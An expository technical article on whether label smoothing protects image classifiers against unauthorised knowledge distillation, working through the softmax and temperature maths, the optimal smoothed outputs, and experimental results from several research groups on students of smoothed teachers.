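# Label smoothing as a defence against distillation

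## Soft targets, distillation and unauthorised students

Label smoothing is a method of training classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Ordinary training pushes a classifier towards giving the correct class of each example a probability of 1. Label smoothing instead trains it to give the correct class most of the probability and to divide the small remainder equally among all the classes. Engineers use it mainly because it tends to make classifiers more accurate.

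Label smoothing also has the side effect of making a classifier's outputs reveal less about how the classes resemble one another. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model by training on its outputs, and these resemblances are part of what the student learns. A model's owner might therefore use label smoothing as a defence against competitors who want to distil the model.

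### From raw scores to a training target

A neural network that classifies images ends in a row of raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, and they can be of any size and either sign. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. A class k with logit z_k receives

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

This function is the softmax. Its output depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A class whose logit is 2.3 higher than another's gets about ten times the probability.

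Training needs a target to hold these probabilities against. The usual target is one-hot: 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between a target y and the network's probabilities p:

H(y, p) = −Σ_k y_k log p_k

With a one-hot target, every term of the cross-entropy loss is zero except the one for the true class, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives that class. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss over all the examples. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − y_k, the predicted probability minus the target, so training raises the true class's logit and lowers the others as long as the true class's probability is below 1.

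It always has less than full probability, because the softmax reaches 1 only when the gap between logits is infinite. Szegedy and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, saw two faults in this endless chase. A network that learns to put full probability on every training label may overfit, meaning that it does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. And ever larger gaps between logits, combined with a slope that never exceeds 1 in size, leave the network less able to adapt. Their remedy was to mix the one-hot target with the uniform distribution, the one that gives every class the same probability. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the target for class k becomes

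y_k(1−α) + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets a target of 0.91 (0.9 plus its 0.01 share of the uniform part), and each of the nine others gets 0.01. A finite gap between logits is now enough to match these targets exactly. The true logit has to exceed each of the others by the natural logarithm of 91, about 4.5, and any larger gap increases the loss.

A soft target is any target that spreads probability over several classes. Label smoothing produces soft targets, but the smoothing adds no information about an example beyond its label. The cross-entropy with a smoothed target is (1−α)H(y, p) + αH(u, p), where u is the uniform distribution and is the same for every example. The smoothed target for a picture of a cat therefore gives "lorry" exactly as much probability as "dog".

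Szegedy and colleagues proposed label smoothing to improve accuracy, in a paper released at the end of 2015 and published in conference proceedings in 2016. The paper did not discuss protecting models. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used a smoothing factor of 0.1. The share of images where the network's top choice was wrong fell from 23.1% to 22.8%, and the share where the true class was missing from its top five fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. These gains were small but took almost no extra effort. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) collected published results from other tasks. Smoothing cut a speech recogniser's word error rate from 8.9% to 7.0% or lower, and raised an English-to-German translator's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 25.3 to 25.8. They also note that many leading image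 classifiers had adopted the method by then. Many models therefore already have whatever protection smoothing gives, even if their owners did not intend it.

### What a student learns from wrong answers

Distillation began as a way of shrinking models. A large network, or an average over several networks, is often too slow and expensive to run for many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators and trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. These outputs are useful even when the true labels are available, as they often are, because the probabilities on the wrong classes contain information that the labels lack. Given a picture of a BMW, a good classifier puts very little probability on "garbage truck", but far more than it puts on "carrot".

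Their other example uses handwritten digits. For one image of a 2, the teacher might assign a probability of 10^-6 to "3" and only 10^-9 to "7". For a 2 written differently, it might do the reverse. Both images have the same label, but the teacher's outputs also show that the first 2 looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7. Inter-class information is what a teacher's probabilities reveal, beyond the label, about how an example resembles the wrong classes. A student with access to it can learn a little about 3s and 7s from an image of a 2.

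The difficulty is that a millionth and a billionth contribute next to nothing to a cross-entropy, so a student could get both badly wrong at no noticeable cost. Hinton and colleagues solve this by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T flattens the probabilities. At T = 20, the value in their main digit experiment, the probability of a 3 for the first 2 rises from a millionth of the probability of a 2 to half of it, and the probability of a 7 rises from a billionth of it to a little over a third. The classes keep the same order, but both probabilities are now large enough to affect training.

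The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher's outputs and goes back to T = 1 once training is over. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, usually has two parts:

(1−β) H(y, p) + β T² H(p^t(T), p(T))

Here p^t stands for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. The first term compares the student with the true label at T = 1, the second compares it with the teacher at temperature T, and β is the mixing weight between them. The gradients from the soft targets shrink roughly as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps a change of temperature from also shifting the balance between label and teacher. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, include the factor in the loss, while Müller and colleagues leave it out. The difference is harmless at β = 1, which both groups chose, because the true labels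 then drop out of the loss and T² only rescales it. Chandrasegaran and colleagues chose this setting to isolate the effect of distillation, and Müller and colleagues say they chose it because accuracy on the training examples was nearly perfect.

Hinton and colleagues also showed that when T is large compared with the logits, and each model's logits are shifted to average zero on every example, distillation amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's. The student is then fitting the teacher's raw scores, including those for classes to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. Fitting these scores can help, but it can also hurt, because ordinary training barely constrains very negative logits and they may be mostly noise. When the student was very small (30 units in each of its two hidden layers), temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked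 better than higher ones.

In the digit experiment, the teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft targets. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors had no regularisation (measures against overfitting), and some of the gain may come from the softness of the targets rather than from what the teacher had learned.

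In a further run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student then made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because the constant that the network adds to the logit for "3" was too low. After they raised it by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so 98.6% is somewhat inflated. The student learned which shapes are 3s from the teacher's probabilities on pictures of other digits. Uniform softening could not have taught it this, because it gives "3" the same probability in every picture.

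### Why an owner might object, and what a copier may hold

The same transfer is unwelcome when the student belongs to a rival. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, give the commercial reason. A good large model takes a great deal of time, money, annotated data and computing power to build, and a competitor who distils it into what they call a knockoff student benefits from that investment without having made it. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which Anthropic accuses three other laboratories of copying its Claude models at scale, adds that a student is unlikely to keep the safeguards the teacher's developer built in against uses such as weapons development.

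Neither reason counts against distillation itself. As Anthropic acknowledges, AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for their customers. Unauthorised distillation differs in lacking permission, though the student it produces may be technically identical to an authorised one. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions.

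What a copier can do depends on what the owner lets out. There are four cases to keep apart:

- Full probabilities, one for every class on every input. This is the setting of Ye and colleagues. The copier never sees the logits, but that is hardly a handicap. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives exactly the softmax at temperature T. Square roots, for instance, give T = 2. An owner who publishes the probabilities has published them at every temperature.
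- A few top probabilities, say those of the five likeliest classes. The copier knows the ratios among these and the total left over for the rest, but not how the rest divides. Distillation from probabilities, whether complete or cut short like this, is logit-based distillation.
- Text only. For a language model the classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary, and the model writes by choosing one token after another. A copier who receives only the writing sees each choice and none of the probabilities behind it. Repeating the same request many times would give an estimate of them, but an outcome with a probability of 10^-6 turns up about once in a million draws. Training on such writing is text-based distillation.
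- The weights. Here the copier can run the model privately, read its logits and the values in its inner layers, and go on training it. Distillation becomes one option among several, useful mainly to someone who wants a smaller model.

In most research on label smoothing and distillation, the copier can see the teacher's full output probabilities, which give it more information than written responses would. The campaigns that Anthropic describes used written responses, so applying evidence from one setting to the other requires an argument that it still holds there.

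### Two roles for one technique

Label smoothing enters this subject in two places. One is the defence itself, in which the owner trains the teacher with smoothing in the hope that students will learn less from it. A teacher trained this way is a smoothed teacher.

Label smoothing can also be used to train a small network on the true labels without a teacher, producing a smoothing-trained student. Its accuracy is a baseline for judging a distilled student. ("Student" is used loosely here, since the network has no teacher, but it usually has the same architecture as the distilled student.) Müller and colleagues explain why the comparison is fair. Both methods fit a model to soft targets, and smoothing is simpler because it needs no teacher, so distillation is worthwhile only if it produces a better student. Ye and colleagues base their definition of an "undistillable" teacher on this comparison.

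*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) treats label smoothing as distillation from a teacher that returns uniform probabilities for every input. Substituting the uniform distribution u for the teacher's probabilities in the distillation loss, and setting T = 1 and β = α, gives the label smoothing loss term by term. Because this uniform teacher provides no information about the input, any advantage a distilled student has over one trained with label smoothing is a rough measure of what the real teacher contributed.

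The teacher and the comparison network are easy to confuse, because either can be described as "trained with label smoothing", and sometimes both appear in one experiment. Müller and colleagues trained a large image network at a range of smoothing factors and used it as a teacher, then trained the small network at a range of smoothing factors with no teacher, as a comparison. Smoothing the teacher may change what a distilled student can learn, whereas smoothing the comparison network changes only the score the student has to beat. A teacher can therefore look better defended just because the comparison network was well tuned.

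Symbols vary between papers. In what follows, α is always the smoothing factor, T the temperature and β the weight on the teacher's outputs, as in Müller and colleagues and Chandrasegaran and colleagues. Szegedy and colleagues and Ye and colleagues call the smoothing factor ε. Ye and colleagues use α for 1/T, the power to which a copier raises the published probabilities, so an α of 0.1 in their paper means a temperature of 10. In *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, τ is the temperature and α is a setting of the distillation loss.

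## What label smoothing removes from a teacher's outputs

A distilled student can learn only what its teacher's outputs contain. The effect of smoothing on those outputs is easiest to see in an ideal network that fits its training targets perfectly. Real networks fit theirs less closely, so their outputs keep some of the information that smoothing would remove in the ideal case.

### The output that minimises the smoothed loss

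Imagine that the same photograph appears many times in the training data, and that a share q_k of its copies carry the label k. Each copy has its own smoothed target. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss over the copies equals the loss against the average target, which is

s_k = (1−α)q_k + α/K

The slope of the loss for each class is the predicted probability minus the target, so it is zero for every class only when p_k = s_k. Because the loss is convex in the logits, this point is the minimum. A network flexible enough to fit each input separately will therefore approach (1−α)q + α/K, where q is the true distribution of labels for that input.

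Random labelling errors lead to the same formula. A network trained on one-hot labels would have the same optimum if each label were replaced, with probability α, by a class drawn at random from all K. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) relies on this equivalence, though in its version a replaced label always changes to a different class. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise* (2022) also finds that uniform label noise multiplies the clean probabilities by one constant and adds another.

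Now suppose the label is certain. The optimum is then the ordinary smoothed target, with 1−α+α/K on the true class and α/K on every wrong one. Dividing the first by the second and taking the logarithm gives the gap between the true logit and any wrong one:

z_true − z_wrong = ln(1 + K(1−α)/α)

With α = 0.1, this gap is ln 91, or about 4.5, for ten classes and ln 9,001, or about 9.1, for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It depends only on the number of classes and the smoothing factor, so an ideal smoothed teacher gives every picture of a cat the same output. For handwritten digits, its outputs no longer show that one 2 looks like a 3 and another like a 7.

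One-hot training doesn't force the wrong classes together in this way, because its loss, −ln p_true, depends on how much probability is left for the wrong classes but not on how they share it. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proves that the smoothed loss is lowest only when the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. For example, with ten classes and α = 0.1, a network might give a picture of a cat 0.91 on "cat" and 0.01 on each of the other nine classes, or it might give 0.91 on "cat", 0.05 on "dog" and 0.005 on each of the other eight. The one-hot loss is 0.094 in both cases, but the smoothed loss is about 0.04 higher in the second. Fur and ears that raise the logit for "cat" tend to raise the one for "dog" too, so the resemblance to a dog can survive one-hot training as a by-product, whereas smoothing penalises it.

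Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, show the mechanism by writing the smoothed loss as the ordinary loss plus a penalty

α(z_true − z̄)

where z̄ is the mean of all K logits. The ordinary loss alone would keep pushing the wrong logits down without limit. The penalty makes this costly, because it lowers the mean. And for a given mean of the wrong logits, their exponentials add up to the smallest total when the logits are equal, so equality is the cheapest arrangement.

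The same expression explains an exception for examples the network misclassifies. The penalty still pulls the true logit down, away from the wrong class ahead of it. The loss as a whole still raises the true logit, but less strongly. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification. When they kept only this part of the penalty, a small image transformer's ImageNet accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 74.2% with no smoothing and 75.9% with the full penalty. A smoothed teacher can therefore be overconfident in its mistakes, and the even spread over wrong classes describes the examples it gets right.

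### Ambiguity in the data survives

When q itself has structure, however, the optimal output retains it. Suppose that seven in ten annotators call a blurred photograph a cat and three in ten call it a dog. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the optimal output is 0.64 for "cat", 0.28 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the others. The ratio of cat to dog falls only from 2.33 to 2.29. A copier who knows α can recover q exactly by subtracting α/K from each output and dividing by 1−α. One who doesn't know α can get α/K from the lowest outputs, which here equal it.

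*Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) analyses label smoothing in logistic regression. A smoothed model's outputs, read directly as probabilities, do not converge to the true probabilities as the data grow, but a modified estimator does.

Smoothing also preserves the order of the classes from most to least likely. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows this for noise that affects all classes alike, up to a threshold. In the formula above, the order is preserved for any α below 1, the threshold at which the label disappears from the target.

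Faint ambiguity is much harder to recover in practice. Suppose the true probability that the picture shows a dog is one in a thousand, and that it shows a lorry is one in a million. Without smoothing, the ideal logits for the two classes differ by 6.9. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the ideal probabilities become 0.0109 and 0.0100, and the logits differ by less than 0.09. In theory the information is still present, but few networks fit their targets closely enough for anyone to extract it. As a rough rule, a wrong class stands out only if its true probability is not small compared with α/K.

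A training set usually contains very little ambiguity that a flexible network can detect. In the standard image collections, nearly every picture appears once, with one label, so q is one-hot for each training example even where a second annotator might have disagreed. The resemblances that Hinton and colleagues found in their digit teacher were absent from the labels and had been added by the network. Smoothing hides these resemblances, which are also what a copier hopes to gain from a teacher beyond the labels. Owners whose data carry several conflicting labels per input get less protection, because the teacher has to reproduce the conflict to fit the data.

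Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, reaches a similar division using information theory. An information bottleneck is a representation that keeps as much information as possible about the label while keeping no more than a set amount about the input. Kudo proves that smoothing finds such optimal representations, with the network's predicted class as the representation, if the model is flexible enough and no input has conflicting labels. In experiments where the same input did have different labels, smoothing was not necessarily optimal. Kudo also found that smoothed models respond less to features unrelated to the label and to features that add nothing once another feature is known. For example, a green background in pictures of cows adds nothing once the animal's shape is known. Responding less to such features is good in a classifier, but it deprives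 a copier of whatever they would have revealed about the input.

### Clusters at equal distances

Müller and colleagues gave the effect a geometric form. The last layer of a classifier computes its logits from the activations of the layer before it, the penultimate layer. If x is the list of these activations and w_k the list of weights for class k, the logit is the product x·w_k. It is related to a distance by

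‖x − w_k‖² = x·x − 2x·w_k + w_k·w_k

The term x·x is the same for every class, so it drops out of the softmax, and w_k·w_k is usually about the same for every class. So w_k acts as a template for its class, and a high logit means the example is close to that template. The difference between two logits is half the difference between the squared distances.

In this picture, an example with equal logits for the wrong classes is equally far from all the wrong templates, and the constant gap fixes how much closer it must be to its own. With ten classes and a gap of 4.5, the squared distance to the true template must be 9 less than the squared distance to each of the others. Ten classes give nine independent logit differences, which fix every example of a class at the same position in the nine dimensions along which the templates differ. Examples of one class may still differ in other directions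 of the penultimate layer, but those differences don't change the probabilities, so someone who sees only the outputs can't detect them.

Müller and colleagues visualised the clusters by choosing three classes at a time and projecting the activations of examples onto the plane through the three classes' templates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on one-hot targets gave broad clusters for aeroplanes, cars and birds. With α = 0.1, the clusters of training examples were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy hardly changed, at 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it. A larger network on ImageNet scored 80.9% either way. A teacher's outputs can therefore lose much of their variety without becoming noticeably worse for ordinary users.

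Their most telling plot shows two similar classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, and a dissimilar one, a fish called the tench. After one-hot training, the two poodle clusters lay close together and examples were spread continuously between the poodles and the tench, so one could see how much a particular poodle resembled a tench. With smoothing, this gradation almost vanished, and the poodles lay along an arc, all about the same distance from the tench template.

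The arc also suggests what information survives smoothing. Position along it separates poodles that look more like the toy breed from those that look more like the miniature. The network had trouble telling these two classes apart even on its training images. When a network cannot separate two classes, its best output divides the probability between them, much as it would if the labels conflicted.

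Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, repeated the exercise with the same three classes and a different ImageNet network, ResNet-50. They too saw the gradation towards the tench disappear. But they also found that smoothing moved the centres of the two poodle clusters apart and reduced their overlap, and argued that this could help a student with the classes that are hardest for it. They accepted that smoothing erases differences among examples of one class.

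Networks trained without smoothing also tend towards tight, evenly spaced clusters if training continues long after they fit their data, a phenomenon known as neural collapse. The examples of each class gather at their class average, and the averages end up at equal distances and angles. Guo and colleagues compared training with and without smoothing over 800 passes through three image collections, using α = 0.05 for smoothing. The smoothed networks approached this arrangement faster and got closer to it.

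They also solved for the exact optimum in a simplified model with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), where the penultimate activations can take any values. In this solution, weight decay has the same effect on the logit gap as a larger smoothing factor. One-hot training with weight decay therefore also has an optimum where the wrong logits are equal. The two training methods differ in how close a real network gets to that optimum before training stops, so training a teacher without smoothing does not guarantee informative outputs.

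In these experiments, the clusters were loosest at very small and very large smoothing factors (α) and changed little between 0.02 and 0.8. Raising α within that range mainly shrinks the logits, so heavier smoothing does not necessarily erase more information.

### Estimating the information in the logits

A plot of three classes can mislead, so Müller and colleagues also quantified the information that label smoothing erases. They measured the mutual information between the training image and the teacher's logits, which is how much knowing the logits reduces uncertainty about which image went in.

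The experiment used 300 training images of aeroplanes and 300 of dogs. X is the index of an image drawn at random from the 600, and Y is the logit for "airplane" minus the logit for "dog". A trained network always returns the same Y for the same image, so the experiment added randomness through data augmentation, which means making small random changes to training images. Here the changes were crops and left-right flips, and they gave each image a spread of Y values.

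The calculation goes as follows. For each image x, average Y over five random versions to get μ_x. Pool the deviations from these averages into one variance σ², and treat the values for each image as following a bell curve with centre μ_x and variance σ². For an observed value y_x from image x, compare how well it fits that image with how well it fits all N images on average:

I ≈ (1/N) Σ_x [ −(y_x − μ_x)²/(2σ²) − ln( (1/N) Σ_x' exp(−(y_x − μ_x')²/(2σ²)) ) ]

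The estimate ranges from 0, when all 600 images give the same values of Y, to ln 600 (about 6.4), when each image has its own well-separated value and Y identifies the image. If the aeroplanes collapse to one point and the dogs to another, any value of Y fits 300 images equally well and the other 300 not at all. The average inside the logarithm is then half the fit to the right image, so the estimate is ln 2, about 0.69. This is one bit, only enough to tell an aeroplane from a dog, and a student already has it from the label.

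The estimate started very small, rose quickly and then slowly declined, both with and without smoothing. The decline was more pronounced with smoothing, and late in training the estimate stayed slightly above ln 2. By this measure, the smoothed teacher's logits contained almost no information beyond what was in the labels.

The result is strong evidence for the collapse, because multiplying all the logits by a constant would leave the estimate unchanged, so smoothing has done more than shrink them. But the estimate covers only one pair of classes, and an easy pair. For a picture of an aeroplane, it uses the gap between the true class and one wrong class, and ignores how the other eight wrong classes compare with each other. It also measures differences between images relative to differences between crops of one image, so a value near ln 2 means that the logits of two dogs differ no more than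 those of two crops of the same dog. A copier who submits unaltered pictures avoids the noise from cropping and may be able to use smaller differences.

### Incomplete erasure in real networks

Everything so far concerns training examples, which smoothing acts on directly. Müller and colleagues concentrated on them because their students learned from the teacher's own training set. The clusters can loosen again on validation examples, which the teacher was not trained on. In their plots for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, one class formed a very tight cluster for training examples but spread towards the centre of the triangle for validation examples, covering the full range from confident to unsure. This helps explain how a smoothed network can still give sensible confidence levels even though its training examples form tiny clusters. It also matters for the defence, because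 an outsider who queries a teacher with new pictures may get more varied answers than one who uses the original training set.

It is unclear how much more label smoothing tightens classes on training examples than on unseen ones. Zhou and colleagues measured the spread of penultimate activations within each class for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Smoothing lowered it from 0.311 to 0.263 on training images and from 0.331 to 0.254 on validation images. The validation images tightened at least as much as the training images, so validation examples do not always spread out again. The finding that they do comes from a different network and dataset, and its plot of three classes is weak evidence against an average over 1,000.

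Zhou and colleagues also tested how useful the compressed activations are for another task. They froze each ImageNet network and trained only a new final layer on it to classify CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 81.4% with the unsmoothed network and 74.6% with the smoothed one. Label smoothing therefore removes information from the network's internal activations as well as its outputs, which would affect a copier who obtained the weights and wanted to reuse the activations for another task.

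The change looks smaller when measured on the output probabilities. Shen and colleagues computed the mean squared distance between the output for each image and the average output for its class. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, smoothing lowered this variance from 0.3217 to 0.3106, and for the smaller ResNet-18 only from 0.3359 to 0.3358. CutMix, a form of augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another, lowered it by about 0.022 in a longer-trained ResNet-50, roughly twice the effect of smoothing. But squared distance is a poor gauge of what a student might use, because it mostly reflects changes in the largest probabilities and barely reflects the tiny ones that a high temperature raises. Ye and colleagues propose a separate defence based on conditional mutual information, which also measures variation among examples that share a label.

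Label smoothing affects a class's average outputs differently from the variation within the class. The averages still show which classes are similar. Chandrasegaran and colleagues fed 1,300 training images of standard poodles to a ResNet-50 trained with α = 0.1 and averaged its outputs. Miniature poodle and toy poodle received clearly higher probabilities than a random selection of unrelated classes, whereas at the theoretical optimum all 999 wrong classes would have received 0.0001. Raising the temperature to 2 brought the probabilities of the two similar breeds closer to that of the true class, while those of the unrelated classes stayed negligible. Shen and colleagues plotted average outputs for the first 100 ImageNet classes and found that the relations between classes also survived smoothing, in a softer form.

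These averages show that a real smoothed teacher still ranks similar classes above dissimilar ones, even on its own training images. They cannot show whether it distinguishes one standard poodle from another, because averaging removes those differences. Information about individual images is more useful to a copier than information about classes. Anyone could guess from the names that poodle breeds resemble each other, but a copier without the teacher would have to train a good classifier to learn that a particular standard poodle looks somewhat like a toy poodle.

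The erasure is incomplete, probably because real training doesn't meet the derivation's assumptions. The derivation assumes that the network can fit every input separately and that training has reached the minimum. Real networks use the same weights for all their inputs, so two breeds with the same coat and muzzle tend to produce similar activations whatever the targets are. Random crops add ambiguity, since a crop that shows only curly fur could come from any poodle. Equal distances between K templates also require a space of at least K−1 dimensions, which image classifiers usually have and language models, with vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, often lack.

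## Whether students of a smoothed teacher learn less

Smoothing removes much but not all of the inter-class information from a teacher's outputs. Someone copying the teacher cares how accurate a student trained on those outputs can be. Three research groups measured this on image classifiers between 2019 and 2022, and each reached a different conclusion, partly because they distilled at different temperatures.

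### A better teacher with a worse student

Müller and colleagues first noticed the problem while trying to replicate the digit experiment of Hinton and colleagues. They trained a teacher with two hidden layers of 1,200 units on randomly shifted digits, using dropout, which switches off random units during training. The teacher got 0.67% of the test digits wrong. A student with 800 units per layer, distilled on unshifted digits, got 0.74% wrong. When they trained the teacher with label smoothing (α = 0.1) instead of dropout, its error fell to 0.59%, but its student's error rose to 0.91%.

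This result is weaker than it looks. The test set has 10,000 digits, so the two students differ by 17 errors, and Müller and colleagues report no repeat runs. Smoothing also replaced dropout, so the missing dropout may explain some of the difference. The worse student still did much better than a network of the same size that Hinton and colleagues trained on labels alone, which got 1.46% wrong. Against that baseline, smoothing the teacher removed only about a quarter of the benefit of distillation.

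Their second experiment, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, was more thorough. The teacher was ResNet-56, a deep network, and the student was AlexNet, an older and weaker design. They trained teachers at smoothing factors from 0 to 0.75 in steps of 0.15, and distilled the unsmoothed teacher at seven temperatures from 1 to 16. They also trained AlexNet without a teacher, using smoothed true labels. Each student result came from five runs with different random seeds.

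Smoothing and a raised temperature both soften the targets, so Müller and colleagues needed a common scale to compare them. They took the average total probability that the targets assigned to the wrong classes and multiplied it by K/(K−1), where K is the number of classes. On this scale, ordinary label smoothing with factor α has a value of α.

Smoothing improved the teacher's accuracy up to α = 0.6. All the students of the unsmoothed teacher beat students trained with label smoothing and no teacher, but the students of smoothed teachers did no better than these and sometimes did worse. This is close to ideal for the teacher's owner, because the teacher becomes more accurate while its outputs help a copier no more than label smoothing, which the copier could apply without the teacher.

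But Müller and colleagues distilled the smoothed teachers only at T = 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether a copier could have recovered something by choosing another temperature. They also tried only one student design. Their smallest nonzero smoothing factor was 0.15, whereas most practitioners use 0.1.

### The argument that smoothing helps students

Shen and colleagues argued that the erased information matters less to a student than the extra distance that smoothing puts between similar classes, such as the two poodle breeds. They tested this on ImageNet and on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, many of which look very similar. The students learned from the teacher's outputs at T = 1, without the true labels. On both datasets, students of smoothed teachers did better than students of unsmoothed teachers.

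Chandrasegaran and colleagues later followed a similar procedure. In their runs at T = 1, the teacher was always a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, training it with label smoothing raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student by 0.07 percentage points and that of a ResNet-50 student by 0.53. On CUB the gains were 0.78 and 0.84 points. The teacher itself gained 0.07 points on ImageNet and 0.48 on CUB, so part of the students' improvement may come from having a more accurate teacher. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also plotted the students' clusters, which Shen and colleagues had not done, and found that the extra distance between two poodle breeds carried over from teacher to student.

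Shen and colleagues also based their case on a metric called stability, which is meant to capture how much a teacher's outputs vary within a class and which smoothing changed little. But the code in their appendix calculates it using only the probability of the true class, and only on validation images. If two teachers both give a cat picture 0.9 for "cat", but one puts nearly all the rest on "dog" and the other spreads it evenly, the code treats their outputs as identical, although a student would learn more from the first. Stability therefore measures how much a teacher's confidence varies, and it cannot show how much inter-class information smoothing has removed.

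Shen and colleagues also found that label smoothing loses its effectiveness when there are many classes or when the data is long-tailed, with most examples in a few classes and very few in each of many others. A plausible reason for the problem with long-tailed data is that the uniform part of the target gives rare and common classes the same probability, which misrepresents how often they occur. An owner with either kind of data may gain no accuracy from smoothing, and protection would then be the only reason to use it.

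### How temperature changes the result

Chandrasegaran and colleagues set out to explain why the two groups disagreed. They distilled smoothed and unsmoothed teachers at temperatures of 1, 2, 3 and 64, and averaged the image results over two or three runs. For the ResNet-18 student on ImageNet, they report these accuracies:

| Temperature | Student of the unsmoothed teacher | Student of the smoothed teacher (α = 0.1) |
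|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| 64 | 66.2% | 65.5% |

(Their supplement gives slightly different figures for the smoothed teacher at the three higher temperatures: 68.8%, 67.7% and 64.5%. The order of the two teachers stays the same.)

At temperature T = 1, smoothing the teacher made almost no difference to the student's score, but at T = 2 or 3 it lowered the score by about three points. Chandrasegaran and colleagues concluded that smoothing and distillation are compatible at low temperatures and incompatible at high ones.

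Their explanation starts from the fact that a real smoothed teacher still favours similar classes. In its average output for standard poodles, "miniature poodle" received at least 100 times the probability of each of 976 other classes. Suppose the correct breed gets 16 times the probability of "miniature poodle". Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reduces this ratio to 4, and a temperature of 3 reduces it to about 2.5. A high temperature therefore brings the two breeds' probabilities closer together in the student's target. In their account, the student then moves its representations of standard poodles towards those of miniature poodles, which undoes the separation that made the smoothed teacher useful. They call this systematic diffusion because the clusters drift towards similar classes rather than in all directions.

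To measure the drift, they took ten target classes, five of them retrievers and five of them snakes. For each target they chose 4 similar and 20 dissimilar classes from WordNet, a database of how words relate in meaning. They represented each class by its centroid, the average of its examples in the student's penultimate layer. The relative distance from target class π to another class k is

d(π, k) = ‖c_π − c_k‖² / Σ_j ‖c_π − c_j‖²

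where c stands for a centroid and the sum runs over all 24 comparison classes. The diffusion index is the average percentage change in d when the temperature rises, here from 1 to 3. A negative index for the similar classes means that they have moved closer.

With both ResNet students, the index for similar classes was negative for all ten targets on training images. The index for dissimilar classes was positive, but this adds little information because the relative distances sum to 1, so a fall in some requires a rise in others.

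The shifts were also small. Averaging the published values over the ten targets gives 1.5% for ResNet-18 and 1.7% for ResNet-50 on training images. Yet ResNet-18 lost 5.0 points of accuracy between T = 1 and T = 3, while ResNet-50 lost 1.2. The shifts on validation images, 3.0% and 0.8%, match the losses better. The drift occurs, but these figures are weak evidence that it causes the whole loss.

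The explanation also has a gap, because the student's logits are divided by the same temperature as the teacher's. A student that matched its targets exactly would reproduce the teacher's logits, up to a constant, at any temperature, so raising the temperature would not make its clusters drift. Temperature matters only because real students can't match their targets exactly and have to trade some errors against others. This would explain why a strong student loses less accuracy. With the smoothed teacher on ImageNet, the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, fell from 69.9% at T = 1 to 58.2% at T = 3, a much larger loss than ResNet-50's.

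### The same temperature does not mean the same softness

Much of the harm at higher temperatures occurs simply because smoothing shrinks the gaps between logits, so dividing the logits by a temperature of 3 leaves a smoothed teacher's outputs much flatter than an unsmoothed teacher's. With 200 classes and α = 0.1, the smoothed training loss is lowest when the true class's logit exceeds the others by 7.5. At T = 3 that gap shrinks to 2.5, and the true class gets only about 6% of the probability.

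Chandrasegaran and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly their CUB teachers spread probability across the 200 classes. Entropy here ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 5.30, when all classes have equal shares. At T = 2, the average entropy was 2.25 for the unsmoothed teacher and 4.55 for the smoothed one. At T = 3, the values were 4.16 and 5.12, so the smoothed teacher's targets were already close to uniform.

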